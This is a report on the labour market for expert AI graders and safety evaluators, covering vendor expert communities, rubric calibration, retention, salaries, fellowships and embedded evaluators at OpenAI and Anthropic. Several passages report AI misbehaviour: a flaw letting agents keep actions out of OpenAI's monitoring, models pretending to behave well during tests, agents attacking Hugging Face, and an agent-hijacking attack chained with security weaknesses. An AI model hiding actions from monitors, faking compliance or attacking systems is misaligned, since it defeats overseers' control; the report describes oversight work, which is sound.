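An expert with another income may also be a more independent judge. She risks only some extra money if she gives a model bad grades, refuses an unreasonable time limit or complains to the vendor. A contractor who needs the next project to pay her rent has much more to lose, and so would an employee with no other income. A vendor that wants candid judgements therefore has good reason to recruit people who still practise, and to take particular care in how it treats the contractors who depend on it.

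## Can a community of experts keep people and improve their judgement?

A data vendor usually deals with its experts one at a time. A pharmacist, for example, grades answers alone, may never hear which of her grades a reviewer changed, and stops when the project ends. Building a community means keeping a stable group across projects, and the prospect of longer work gives its members a reason to stay. It also means putting them in touch with each other and with the researchers who use their work. They may review each other's grades, take training, get credit in publications, or calibrate by grading the same hard cases and comparing their reasons.

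A programme can keep people without improving their judgement. For example, newsletters and meetups might hold a pharmacist's interest for years without changing any of the grades they give.

### How a disagreement improves a rubric

Suppose two hospital pharmacists grade the same AI model's answer about a patient with low potassium. One line of the rubric gives 5 points for checking kidney function. The answer recommends a cautious first dose of potassium, with a kidney test before the second. The pharmacist who works in an emergency department gives 5 points, but the one who works on a kidney ward gives none, because the patient gets potassium before anyone knows whether his kidneys can clear it.

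A vendor could average the two grades and record 2.5, which neither pharmacist thinks is right. If the pharmacists talk instead, the first can explain that this patient's heart rhythm is already disturbed, so waiting for the test may be riskier than giving a small dose. The second accepts that, but points out that the rubric would give the same 5 points even if the patient had no symptoms and could easily wait. So they split the rubric line in two. For a stable patient, the model must ask for the test before giving any potassium. For a patient with a disturbed rhythm, it may start cautiously and test before the second dose. The pharmacists had disagreed because the rubric didn't cover urgency and each of them was used to only one kind of patient.

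The two pharmacists have to grade before they talk, or the less confident one may copy the other and hide the disagreement. Then they have to work out whether the disagreement came from a slip, a gap in the rubric or a real difference in professional practice. If it's a real difference, the rubric should accept both answers. Finally, everyone who used the old line has to get the new wording and the answers they need to regrade. If 240 answers delayed the kidney test in this way, regrading them at 15 minutes each would take 60 hours and cost a client about $10,000 at Mercor's average rate plus margin, compared with $169 for a half-hour conversation between the two pharmacists at the start.

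Keeping the same experts matters because correcting an error helps most when the person who made it grades again. Experts also learn things about a rubric that nobody wrote down. If that takes 20 hours, someone who stays for 40 hours spends half of that time learning, while someone who stays for 200 spends a tenth.

### What the programmes offer

Scale AI's *Building the Human Frontier Collective* (2025) introduced a "new community" of researchers and other experts in November, though Scale had been recruiting for it since at least May. Members write hard problems for models, criticise the answers, and attend roundtables and talks. Some also work directly with Scale's researchers, and one doctoral student said that building benchmarks with them was among the most rewarding parts of her time there. Scale says members have co-authored papers, including PropensityBench and SciPredict.

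The terms are looser than the word "collective" suggests. Scale AI's *STEM Fellow* advertisement describes members as independent contractors with no minimum commitment. It says most work 10–25 hours a week and learn a project's pay when Scale matches them to it. The July 2025 version estimated a six-month term that could be extended. A later version sets no end date, so the work could last longer, but this isn't guaranteed.

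Handshake, a careers platform for students and graduates, runs a similar scheme for academics. UW ECE (2025), a university engineering department, passed on to its students an invitation to join "a community" of scholars from top universities. Handshake tells universities that fellows earn $30–125 an hour on projects lasting from two weeks to more than three months. New fellows take about two hours of online training, pass a quiz, and then get reviewers' feedback on a practice task. Handshake pays for this time, which makes it a firmer commitment to training than a programme of talks.

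Senior academics can earn more. USC Viterbi's *Handshake Opportunity* (2026) advertised $160–185 an hour for professors and postdoctoral researchers to judge how well a model read their own published papers. This is a good use of experts because few reviewers know a paper as well as its author. However, an author may be slow to admit that the model has found a real weakness. The work was expected to last only about five weeks, but the advertisement cited a "strong likelihood of extension".

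In 2023 OpenAI set up its Red Teaming Network so that it could call on a standing group of outside experts instead of finding new ones before each major release. It recruited in fields from chemistry to child safety, paid members for the projects they joined, and offered them a way to talk to each other between projects. Members worked under confidentiality agreements, and some might contribute as little as 5–10 hours a year. OpenAI also said it would emphasise new perspectives in later rounds of testing. New perspectives help to find new faults, but a member who works five hours a year has little chance to learn from earlier mistakes.

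Applications closed in December 2023, and OpenAI's page still listed them as closed in late 2026. The network continued after applications closed, and OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) described it in April 2025 as part of the company's testing. That November, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described other arrangements, including biology experts who tried their own scenarios on a model trained not to refuse, but did not name the network. OpenAI may have absorbed the network into its wider red teaming. At least one tester returned. ControlPlane, a security consultancy, lists four OpenAI releases that its employee Torin van den Bulk helped to test.

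There is no known retention figure for any of these programmes, but Handshake planned to measure retention. Its advertisement for a *Senior Program Lead, Fellow Experience*, who would run a group of fellows for a single frontier lab, lists retention and completion rates among the numbers to monitor. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, a rough count by outsiders, estimates that 80% of alumni of AI safety research fellowships now work in the field.

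Membership numbers would be a poor measure of retention, because a fellow with no minimum commitment can remain a member for a year without grading anything. It would be more useful to know what share of the experts who did paid work in one quarter did so again a year later. It would also help to know how many of the others had turned work down, since experts may stop because they no longer want the work or because the vendor has no projects to offer.

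### Do people get better with experience?

Experience seems to help experts a little, but the evidence is limited. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026) asked 25 people to identify 20 techniques of social influence in AI-generated dialogues. Ten were psychologists or communication experts, and the rest were adolescents, parents and teachers. Over about four weeks, each person labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others, then the same 30 again.

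The experts' agreement with each other rose from 0.383 to 0.405, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The non-experts' agreement fell slightly, from 0.290 to 0.286, and the change for the whole group was not statistically significant. The later labels were slightly more useful as examples for a language model, whose score rose from 0.521 to 0.536 when given 30 of them. But the same 25 people produced the labels used to score the model, so it may have learned the group's habits rather than the right answers.

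Everyone became more confident, including the non-experts. So if a vendor asks its experts whether they are improving, they will probably say yes, whether or not it is true.

A stable group can also get worse. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, had three students label the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, their native language. The students first trained together on 65 tweets and discussed their disagreements. They then worked separately, and none of them used the labelling tool's comment field. All three stayed to the end, but their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, which means that two students gave a tweet the same label roughly 94% of the time at first and 70% at the end.

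Two of the students increasingly gave the same label many times in a row, which suggests they were paying less attention. Timing was the strongest predictor of agreement. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labelled a tweet within a minute of each other, and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first from the last. Abdulmumin and colleagues think coursework led the students to spread out their work, and they attribute the high agreement partly to a shared context. But the students labelled about a quarter of the tweets within the same minute, so a simpler explanation may be that they sometimes sat together and talked. If so, the 0.98 overstates how well three independent judges agree.

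Older studies mostly found that practice helps. In *Annotating Ambiguous Images* (2023), people who labelled biomedical images became more accurate over repeated rounds. *Microtask crowdsourcing for disease mention annotation in PubMed abstracts* (2014) found only a weak link between practice and accuracy among crowdworkers. Those who completed at least 100 abstracts scored 0.791 on average, compared with 0.764 for all workers, and the difference may exist because weaker workers left early.

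Replacing people can also lower quality. In *What's Mine becomes Yours* (2024), a study of paraphrases in interviews, crowdworkers who joined later passed fewer quality checks and took longer. The researchers couldn't explain this, but they recruited everyone at once for later studies. None of these studies followed physicians or lawyers for a year on a lab's project, which is the evidence a lab would most want.

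A lab doesn't need a community to get consistent data. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) reached an agreement of 0.89 with more than 6,400 annotators. They collected three to five independent judgements of each pair of answers, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the pair if even those differed widely. This filtering probably works well for training a model on common preferences. But it would discard the pharmacists' disagreement about potassium, which showed what was wrong with the rubric.

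### Forecasters and eye specialists

Better evidence that working in groups improves judgement comes from outside AI. In the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament funded by the US intelligence community, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues randomly assigned volunteers to forecast world events alone or in teams, with or without training in probability. They reported in 2014 that both teamwork and training improved accuracy. Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than a comparison between experts who chose to stay and experts who left.

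Unlike most graders, however, forecasters eventually learn whether they were right, for example from the outcome of an election or ceasefire negotiation. A pharmacist who grades an invented case has no real outcome to check her grade against, and may hear only that her colleagues disagree.

Medical panels resemble the graders' situation more closely. In 2018 Krause, Gulshan and colleagues had retinal specialists grade photographs of diabetic patients' eyes independently, then discuss their disagreements until they reached a consensus. The discussion caught signs of disease that a majority vote had missed, most often tiny bulges in the blood vessels. A specialist who has seen such a bulge can point it out to colleagues who would otherwise outvote her.

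A panel can still agree on something that its profession does not, as happened with the clinicians who wrote the potassium cases.

### When a close group shares its mistakes

Calibration can make a group of experts worse at catching errors even as each expert improves. If two pharmacists each miss a share p of dangerous doses, and the correlation between their misses is r, they both miss a share p² + r·p(1−p). Suppose each misses 20% at first and the correlation is 0.2, so both miss 7.2%. After months of working together, each misses only 15%, but they have learned the same habits and the correlation is 0.6, so both now miss 9.9%. They also agree on about 90% of dangerous doses, up from 74%, so a manager who looks only at agreement will think the checking has improved.

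These numbers are invented, but vendors may well give their annotators shared habits. Wang and colleagues noticed that annotators from Scale tended to give firm preferences, while those from another vendor, Translated, hedged more. They suspected that Scale had trained its annotators, perhaps unintentionally, to make stronger judgements, though the two groups also worked on different questions.

A lab should keep the group but check its judgement with hidden errors and outside experts. It should also add a few new members at a time, which would preserve most of the group's experience. These measures are inexpensive, but a group that is proud of how often its members agree may not welcome them.

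### Is community a substitute for pay?

Scale's advertisement promises events, contact with leading researchers and a chance at authorship, but gives no hourly rate. Authorship may be worth a lot to a doctoral student looking for an academic post and almost nothing to a hospital pharmacist. Confidentiality can also limit opportunities to publish. OpenAI's sample contract terms require outside assessors to get the company's written approval before they publish.

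The clearest test is whether the vendor pays for calibration time. An expert may enjoy discussing hard cases unpaid, but she will probably skip the discussion in a busy week, and the rubric will be worse for it. Handshake's rates for professors show that a vendor can offer both good pay and a community. Without pay, a community is likely to keep mostly people who need the credential or can afford to work for less.

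### Whose community is it?

A community of experts usually belongs to the vendor, not the lab. Handshake, for example, contracts with fellows and pays them itself, even if a lab has a dedicated group. A lab that changes vendors may therefore lose the whole group. Bianet, a Turkish news site, interviewed a consultant for Yandex, a Russian technology company. His team of 30 had come to trust its leaders over two years, then learned by email that the project was over. He concluded that the trust "clearly didn't mean anything".

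A lab could require in its vendor contract that the same experts return for related projects, and that the lab may contact them if it changes vendor. Vendors would probably resist the second condition or charge for it, because their lists of experts are much of what they sell. The lab could also build its own group, as OpenAI did with its red teamers. In 2024 OpenAI also ran an expert training programme through the OpenAI Forum, whose members labelled data and evaluated models. But a lab's own community depends just as much on the lab's priorities, and an expert who criticises the company may worry about being invited back.

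### Groups that workers form themselves

Experts can also organise without the vendor. Applicants already use Reddit to swap advice about Mercor's interviews, and workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk have long used a site called Turkopticon to warn each other about clients who pay badly or reject good work. Such groups help people avoid bad projects, but confidentiality agreements stop members from improving their judgement by discussing hard cases.

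Unions have won higher pay for raters who were employees. The Alphabet Workers Union campaigned with people who rated search results for Google through the vendor Appen, and at the start of 2023 their pay rose to at least $14 an hour. Google ended its contract with Appen the following year, and many of the raters lost the work. Better-qualified raters have also lost work. In September 2025 WIRED reported that GlobalLogic, another Google contractor, had laid off more than 200 people who evaluated AI products, many of them with advanced degrees, during a dispute over pay and conditions. Some workers said the company was punishing them for organising, and two filed complaints with the federal labour board.

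Most of the experts whom vendors recruit can't take even that step in the United States, because the law that protects union organising excludes independent contractors. They may also break competition law if they agree on a minimum rate among themselves. The European Commission has taken a softer line since 2022, when it said that self-employed people who work through digital platforms could bargain collectively with those platforms. Scale's $12.5 million settlement came from a lawsuit, which did not require a union.

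Professional associations might do more for oversight than a union could. A pharmacists' association could publish standards for grading medical AI, such as paid time for a second opinion and no fixed time limit on dangerous cases. It couldn't force a vendor to follow them, but a physician or pharmacist with other work could refuse projects that didn't meet them.

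## Who can hire AI safety specialists, and on what terms?

AI safety specialists usually work full-time for one employer, unlike physicians, who can grade answers for several labs and still see patients. A nonprofit therefore loses all of an evaluator's time when she leaves for a lab. Large developers compete for these specialists with nonprofits, universities and governments. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also began bringing in embedded evaluators, outside testers with access similar to an employee's, which adds to demand for the same small group.

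### How large is the field?

About 1,100 full-time-equivalent staff worked on AI safety in 2025, according to EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources*. Around 600 did technical work, such as testing models or studying how they work internally, and 500 worked on policy and governance. The figures come from someone who used web searches and an AI research tool to find organisations that present themselves as working on AI safety, then estimated each one's staff from its website. A similar count in 2022 put the total at 400.

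Grouping the technical organisations by type gives a rough split.

| Type of employer | Technical safety staff, 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs | 90 | 15% |
| Universities | 130 | 21% |
| Governments | 50 | 8% |
| Nonprofits, smaller companies and others | 350 | 56% |

The labs' figure is probably much too low. The count gives Anthropic 40 people, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5, but a lab's website rarely shows who works on safety. Anthropic (2026) names 13 potential mentors for safety research alone in its advertisement for research fellows. If the company had only 40 safety specialists, a third of them would be on that list.

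Other entries are uncertain too. One nonprofit appears twice, with 10 staff in one place and 40 in another. A university centre is listed with 10 people, but a researcher there thought it had about 18. Many Chinese groups are missing. The technical total of about 620 also includes 48 people at MATS, Constellation and the London Initiative for AI Safety, which run fellowships or shared workspaces for researchers.

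EA Crux Project reports a much larger estimate of "several thousand people" from the careers charity 80,000 Hours. That figure includes researchers at major labs and universities who work on serious AI risks without belonging to a safety organisation. The two estimates are compatible because they count different groups. For example, a professor who spends half her time on ways to make models more reliable would count only in the larger one.

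If the technical group kept growing at its long-run rate of 21% a year, it would have reached about 750 by September 2026. Concern about safety is more common than safety work. In July 2026, more than 1,300 frontier lab employees signed an open letter warning that AI might be developing faster than people could control it, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese report based on a Business Insider interview. That exceeds the 2025 count for the whole field.

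### METR's unfilled posts

Hiring at METR, the nonprofit that measures AI systems' time horizons, gives better evidence of whether oversight lacks qualified people or only enough of their time, which counts of missing tests could not show. An early METR advertisement offered research scientists $158,000–365,000. A later one, *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, offered $250,000–450,000, and more for exceptional people. By August 2026 the top advertised salary was $503,000, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. METR then had about 35 employees, up from 31 in the 2025 count.

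Beth Barnes, who founded METR after working at OpenAI, said that she would ideally make the team many times larger and could raise the money, but that METR was held back by the supply of suitable people. METR's fundraising supports her claim about money. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) shows that it was looking for about $5 million for each of its main lines of work, and its *Updates* page reports that it raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Even if each employee cost $700,000 a year with overheads, that would pay for a staff of 35 for almost three years.

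So METR raised its pay, had money left over and still grew slowly, as we would expect if suitable candidates were scarce. But METR also decides who counts as suitable, and its *Careers* page describes coding screens, take-home tests, interviews and an in-person trial of about two days. A less demanding employer would find more candidates, though probably not ones whom a lab's researchers would take seriously in a disagreement about a result. Barnes also has an interest in presenting her organisation as needing support, although a charity that wants donations would normally say it lacked money.

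Some of the limits on outside testing have nothing to do with hiring. In an online discussion, a METR representative argued that labs' unwillingness to share access and information was a bigger obstacle than METR's own capacity. If so, labs that start sharing more will make the shortage of people more obvious.

### Who pays what?

Published salaries are hard to compare because the jobs differ and the labs also pay in shares. METR describes its base salaries as "competitive with top AI labs", but even if they are, the gap in total pay could be large. Suppose a lab and a nonprofit both offer $400,000 a year, and the lab adds shares worth $1.2 million over four years. The lab's offer is then worth $700,000 a year. If the shares triple in value, the offer is worth $1.3 million a year. A nonprofit has no shares to offer, and few donors would be comfortable funding salaries that high.

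| Employer and post | Advertised pay |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, head of preparedness (December 2025) | $555,000 plus equity |
| METR, highest advertised salary (August 2026) | $503,000 |
| METR, research staff | $250,000–450,000 |
| Anthropic, analysts of weapons and other misuse (July 2026) | mid- to upper-$200,000s |
| Anthropic, research fellows (2026) | $3,850 a week, or about $200,000 a year |
| UK AI Security Institute, technical staff (2025) | £65,000–145,000 |
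| US civil service, usual ceiling (2025) | about $195,000 |

OpenAI's post is senior, so its pay is weak evidence of what an ordinary evaluator earns there. Google DeepMind and Meta also pay partly in shares. The largest reported offers, such as the $100 million signing bonuses that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta had offered his staff in 2025, were mostly for people who make models more capable. Those offers still affect safety teams, because a good machine-learning engineer can usually do either capabilities or safety work.

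Governments are furthest behind on pay. The UK institute's top salary, roughly $190,000, is less than METR's minimum for research staff. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is normally subject to the federal pay ceiling, and the EU AI Office hires many of its specialists on the European Commission's fixed pay scales. None of these bodies can easily raise their offers when a lab offers more. They can still recruit people who want a few years of public service, but they will find it harder to keep people who become good at the job and know what the labs would pay.

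Universities also pay less than AI labs. Hashim, in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, reports median salaries of $80,000–124,000 for American professors of philosophy, political science and economics. An entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much.

### Access, independence and the freedom to publish

Many specialists accept less money for work they find more interesting or useful, so pay alone doesn't predict where they will go. At a lab they can study a model months before its release, use large amounts of computing power, and see how a test result affects the product. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who joined OpenAI in June 2026, argued that decisions hidden inside the companies would matter more to AI's future than most people realise, and that understanding them meant "going in". Hashim suggests that this access may tempt specialists even more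 than the salary.

Outside bodies can sometimes give specialists access to several companies' models. METR's staff used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report, along with information about how the companies used them, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). Anthropic employees normally couldn't test OpenAI's unreleased models. METR may therefore be the better place to work for someone who wants to know whether a fault is peculiar to one company.

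Government testers get early access as well. CAISI's team studied ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user, before its release and attacked it afterwards. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two security weaknesses the team found. The testers first thought the agent's defences made these weaknesses useless to an attacker. They then combined the weaknesses with a trick that hijacks the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. The project needed expertise in both ordinary cybersecurity and AI agents, and specialists in either field can earn far more than $195,000 elsewhere.

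Outside researchers can also, at least in principle, publish results that embarrass a lab, and they can tell the public that they don't depend on the company for their pay. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though labs give it free access and computing credits. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes the credits as an exchange for help with testing models. This support leaves METR somewhat dependent on the labs, since a company could make some of METR's work impossible by withdrawing access.

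A safety specialist knows which lab she will be working for, so the lab's mission can help recruit her. But METR and the government institutes also have safety missions, so Anthropic's may help persuade a specialist to choose it over Meta and do much less to persuade her to leave METR.

### From fellow to researcher

Fellowships are a common way into the field. MATS, an independent programme, pairs early-career researchers with experienced mentors for about three months, and planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in the summer of 2026. OpenAI also has a safety fellowship. The rough estimate mentioned earlier, that 80% of safety fellowship alumni now work in the field, suggests that fellowships produce safety specialists, though many alumni would presumably have entered the field anyway.

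Anthropic publishes unusually detailed terms for its fellows, who work full-time for four months on a project meant to produce something public, such as a paper. They get mentoring from Anthropic's researchers, a desk in Berkeley or London if they want one, and about $15,000 a month for computing and other research expenses. Applicants don't need previous experience, but they must already have the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada, because Anthropic can't sponsor visas for fellows. This excludes many good candidates whom it could sponsor for a full-time job.

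AI safety doesn't seem short of capable beginners. More than 80% of fellows in one early cohort produced papers, and between 25% and 50% of fellows in earlier cohorts received full-time offers from Anthropic. If both figures applied to a group of 100 fellows, at least 30 would write a paper without getting an offer. Anthropic helps some of these people move to other safety organisations.

The programme is also a fairly expensive way to recruit. Each fellow costs about $127,000, made up of about $67,000 for four months' stipend and $60,000 for research, not counting the mentors' time. At the published offer rates, that is $250,000–510,000 per job offer, and the cost per hire is higher because some fellows will turn the offer down. Anthropic also gets the research, which may well be worth the money by itself.

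Mentors' time is harder to buy. If a fellow needs three hours of a mentor's time each week for 17 weeks, and one fellow in three gets an offer, Anthropic uses about 150 mentor hours per offer, or nearly a month of an experienced researcher's work. That is worthwhile if the new person stays for several years, but the mentor has to find the time now, perhaps while also testing a model due for release next month. MATS planned for nearly as many mentors as fellows, so a programme that wants to double its intake has to find many more mentors.

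Experienced researchers therefore seem to be the scarcest group, which also makes mentors scarce, since they are the same people. METR is willing to exceed its advertised range for "very experienced and exceptional" candidates, which also suggests a shortage. The shortage is slow to correct. Anthropic's fellows mostly work with public models and outside computing services, so they leave with little practice investigating an unreleased system inside a lab, the experience that embedded evaluation most requires. They can get that experience only by joining a lab or one of the few outside organizations that labs allow in.

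Some of the new talent won't work on safety. Anthropic has expanded its original safety fellowship into five areas, including reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and the performance of its computing systems. One suggested project is to build training environments that improve Claude's capabilities in the fellow's field. The expansion makes sense for Anthropic because the skills overlap heavily, but an increase in fellows would be poor evidence that the supply of safety specialists is growing.

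### People who understand weapons

A machine-learning researcher can learn to write a fair coding test in a few months, but learning to judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a radiological weapon takes much longer, and few people outside governments have that skill.

In July 2026 Anthropic was advertising for enforcement analysts, who stop people from using Claude for serious harm. *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* (Constantin, 2026) describes one post for radiological and nuclear harms and others for chemicals and explosives, financial fraud and cybercrime. The analysts don't write code. Anthropic wanted practical knowledge of subjects such as biology or explosives, and the ability to think like an attacker trying to get past its defences.

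Spotting misuse requires both subject knowledge and an understanding of how people disguise their intentions. A chemist may recognise a dangerous recipe at once but miss a user who asks for it in twelve harmless-looking pieces over a week. Someone with a background in fraud might spot the pattern but not know which piece matters. Few people can do both, so a lab will often have to hire two people who work closely together or spend time training one.

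Anthropic's salaries for these posts are well above what most civil servants can earn. An official at the federal pay ceiling who moved to a job paying $270,000 would get a raise of nearly 40%, not counting equity. If she had been one of a dozen people in her agency who understood a particular agent or device, the government would lose a noticeable part of its knowledge when Anthropic hired this one analyst.

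Security clearances complicate the exchange. In the United States, a person can get a clearance only if a government agency or an approved contractor sponsors her, and she remains bound by secrecy after she leaves the cleared job. If a former weapons designer at a lab sees a model give the correct value for a secret quantity, she may not be allowed to tell her colleagues that it is correct or write it into a rubric, because doing so would confirm the secret. She can block the answer, but others might infer too much from the block. A proper test requires officials in a classified setting, as Anthropic had when it worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration.

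For the most sensitive nuclear questions, then, hiring a specialist away from the government may achieve less than working with her while she stays there. The case for hiring is stronger in cybersecurity, where much of the best knowledge is already in private companies and testers can try an attack on a copy of the system. Biology is in between, since much of the knowledge is public but judging how it fits together takes experience. Anthropic also uses outsiders in biology, such as SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August 2026 risk report.

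### Embedded evaluators

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, the safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its AI agents. The researchers could read internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and the devices it gave them stayed in the building (*External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, Reuters report in The Straits Times).

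In three weeks, the evaluators found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions out of the monitoring system. OpenAI received a 61-page report and said it had fixed everything that affected its safeguards in use, though the evaluators had not checked the fixes. The public got a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The evaluators could not independently disclose anything OpenAI removed.

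Under an agreement announced on 15 October, Anthropic gives six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* lists the exceptions as customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks those redactions were justified.

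METR is the only body with this level of access. Anthropic has two lower tiers, and SecureBio, on the lowest, needs the company's approval before it publishes. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's announcement set out four conditions for an outside evaluator. The evaluator needs enough expertise to notice when a test has failed, for instance because the model is only pretending to behave well, as well as independence from the company, sufficient access, and freedom to publish. Anthropic can grant access and freedom to publish, but it can't create expertise, and it controls part of the evaluator's independence because labs choose their own evaluators.

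OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four organisations. thezvi describes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models might secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce has six weeks to assess the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire is studying what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

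OpenAI has given evaluators less than the "employee-like access" Altman promised in September. They can't read the company's internal Slack, and Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also can't publish something it learned from a conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. OpenAI said no standards exist yet for such work and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

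This work takes people the evaluators can hardly spare. Six employees are about a sixth of METR's staff, and Apollo's six would be nearly a third of the 19 people it had in the 2025 count. If five frontier developers each wanted a permanent team of six, they would need 30 people, almost as many as METR employs. Between June and November, METR also tested new OpenAI and Anthropic models before release, investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face, and reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. With this workload, METR might give lower priority to measuring how long humans take on 26 long tasks.

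Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic had compared the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but Krell said banks get whole teams, rotating staff and processes that regulators have examined for decades. He expected METR's people to spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents.

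The OpenAI pilot suggests that he is right about assurance but that small teams are still worth having. Suppose a lab's systems contain five serious faults, scattered at random, and a small team has time to examine a fifth of the systems thoroughly. The team has a 67% chance of finding at least one fault, but on average it will miss four. So two people can easily produce alarming findings in three weeks, but the lab may still be unsafe after fixing those faults, and a team that finds nothing has provided very little evidence that the lab is safe.

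More evaluators would help, and so would better access for existing ones. Employees can tell a visiting evaluator where to look, which may save weeks of reading. Evaluators are very scarce, and a lab that restricts their conversations with employees wastes their time.

### Do labs strengthen safety or drain its outside checks?

The case for labs hiring these specialists is that labs build the models, so an employee who finds a fault may be able to get it fixed before anyone uses the model. An outsider has to get access, write a report and hope that the company acts on it. A lab without capable safety staff could also do little with an outside report, because nobody there would know which findings were serious.

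A capable insider can also make outside oversight work much better, but only while the company allows it. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the two organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack, and they would have struggled without someone like him to explain the systems. OpenAI later dismissed him and two other safety employees, and he then accused the company of quietly retreating from its promise of employee-like access.

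Hashim, by contrast, sees a brain drain. In 2026 the economists Chad Jones, Anton Korinek and Alex Imas left academic posts for Google DeepMind or the Anthropic Institute, and the philosophers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Henry Shevlin joined DeepMind. Few of them are safety specialists in the narrow sense, but they were well placed to criticise the companies from outside. Hashim compares them to officials who move between a regulator and the industry it regulates, and whose incentives may shift without their noticing.

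Losing specialists to AI labs matters most when the outside oversight organization is small. If METR lost three people who could lead an embedded team, it might have to leave one lab unexamined. The lab that hired them would add three researchers to a safety department that already had dozens. The three would probably do more for oversight at METR, unless the lab gave them authority that its existing staff lacked.

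Labs can also buy the outside organizations that evaluate them. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, thezvi notes, citing The Information, and Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could be more useful on its own. Even a very large offer can therefore fail, but outside capacity is still fragile, because OpenAI would have owned one of its outside evaluators if Goodfire had accepted.

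But people also move from labs to outside evaluators. METR, the leading outside evaluator, exists partly because its founder, Barnes, learned the work at OpenAI and DeepMind. METR also recruits from the safety community. A participant in the online discussion mentioned earlier named 14 METR staff who had been in the field for years and would probably be working on a related project if METR did not exist. METR may therefore have hired people who would otherwise have worked for other nonprofits.

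The worry that hiring by labs will drain outside bodies of expertise seems justified for experienced evaluators and for weapons specialists in government, but much less so for new researchers. Hiring a promising fellow adds to the supply of people who will be able to test the lab's models in five years, while hiring one of METR's team leaders mostly moves existing skill to a place where the public can't see the results. Labs could reduce the damage by lending experienced staff to outside bodies for a year or two, and by paying for more training places that don't lead to jobs with the lab.

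Lending staff would create a conflict of interest, because an evaluator who expects to return to Anthropic, or who still owns its shares, has a reason to go easy on the company. The usual remedy is a waiting period between working for a company and judging it. Banks and their regulators can manage this because they have thousands of qualified people to draw on. If METR barred anyone who had worked at a frontier lab in the past two years, it would exclude many of the people who know best how these labs work.

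## Do safety-oriented labs keep their safety researchers?

A safety specialist may need months to learn how a lab's systems work, and the lab loses much of that knowledge if she quits. The most widely quoted retention figures come from the venture capital firm SignalFire (2025). It estimated that 80% of people who joined Anthropic were still there two years later, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as in the opposite direction, and for DeepMind the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor. These figures cover all staff, so they don't measure how well any lab keeps its safety researchers.

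### What 80% means for a team of 50

If people leave at a constant rate, the share who stay for two years is the square of the share who stay for one. Two-year retention of 80% therefore means about 11% leave each year. The table shows the effect on a team of 50 that hires nobody new.

| Employer | Two-year retention | Share leaving each year | Remaining after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 32 |
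| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | 30 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 22 |
| Meta | 64% | 20% | 20 |

Keeping the team at 50 would mean replacing about five people a year at Anthropic's departure rate, and about nine at OpenAI's. If the replacements came through a programme like Anthropic's fellowship, which uses roughly 150 hours of mentors' time per job offer, the four extra hires would take about 600 hours a year from the team's most experienced people. In practice, departures are less evenly spread, because people often wait to leave until they have earned a block of shares.

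Press accounts differ on whom SignalFire counted. Its own report describes the share of people hired at least two years earlier who were still there at the end of their second year. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* gives hiring dates of 2021 to early 2023, which is consistent with that description. But *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) describes employees "hired over the last two years", which would include people who had just arrived. If Nolan's description were correct and hiring had been steady, 80% retention would mean about 21% left each year, nearly double the rate in the table.

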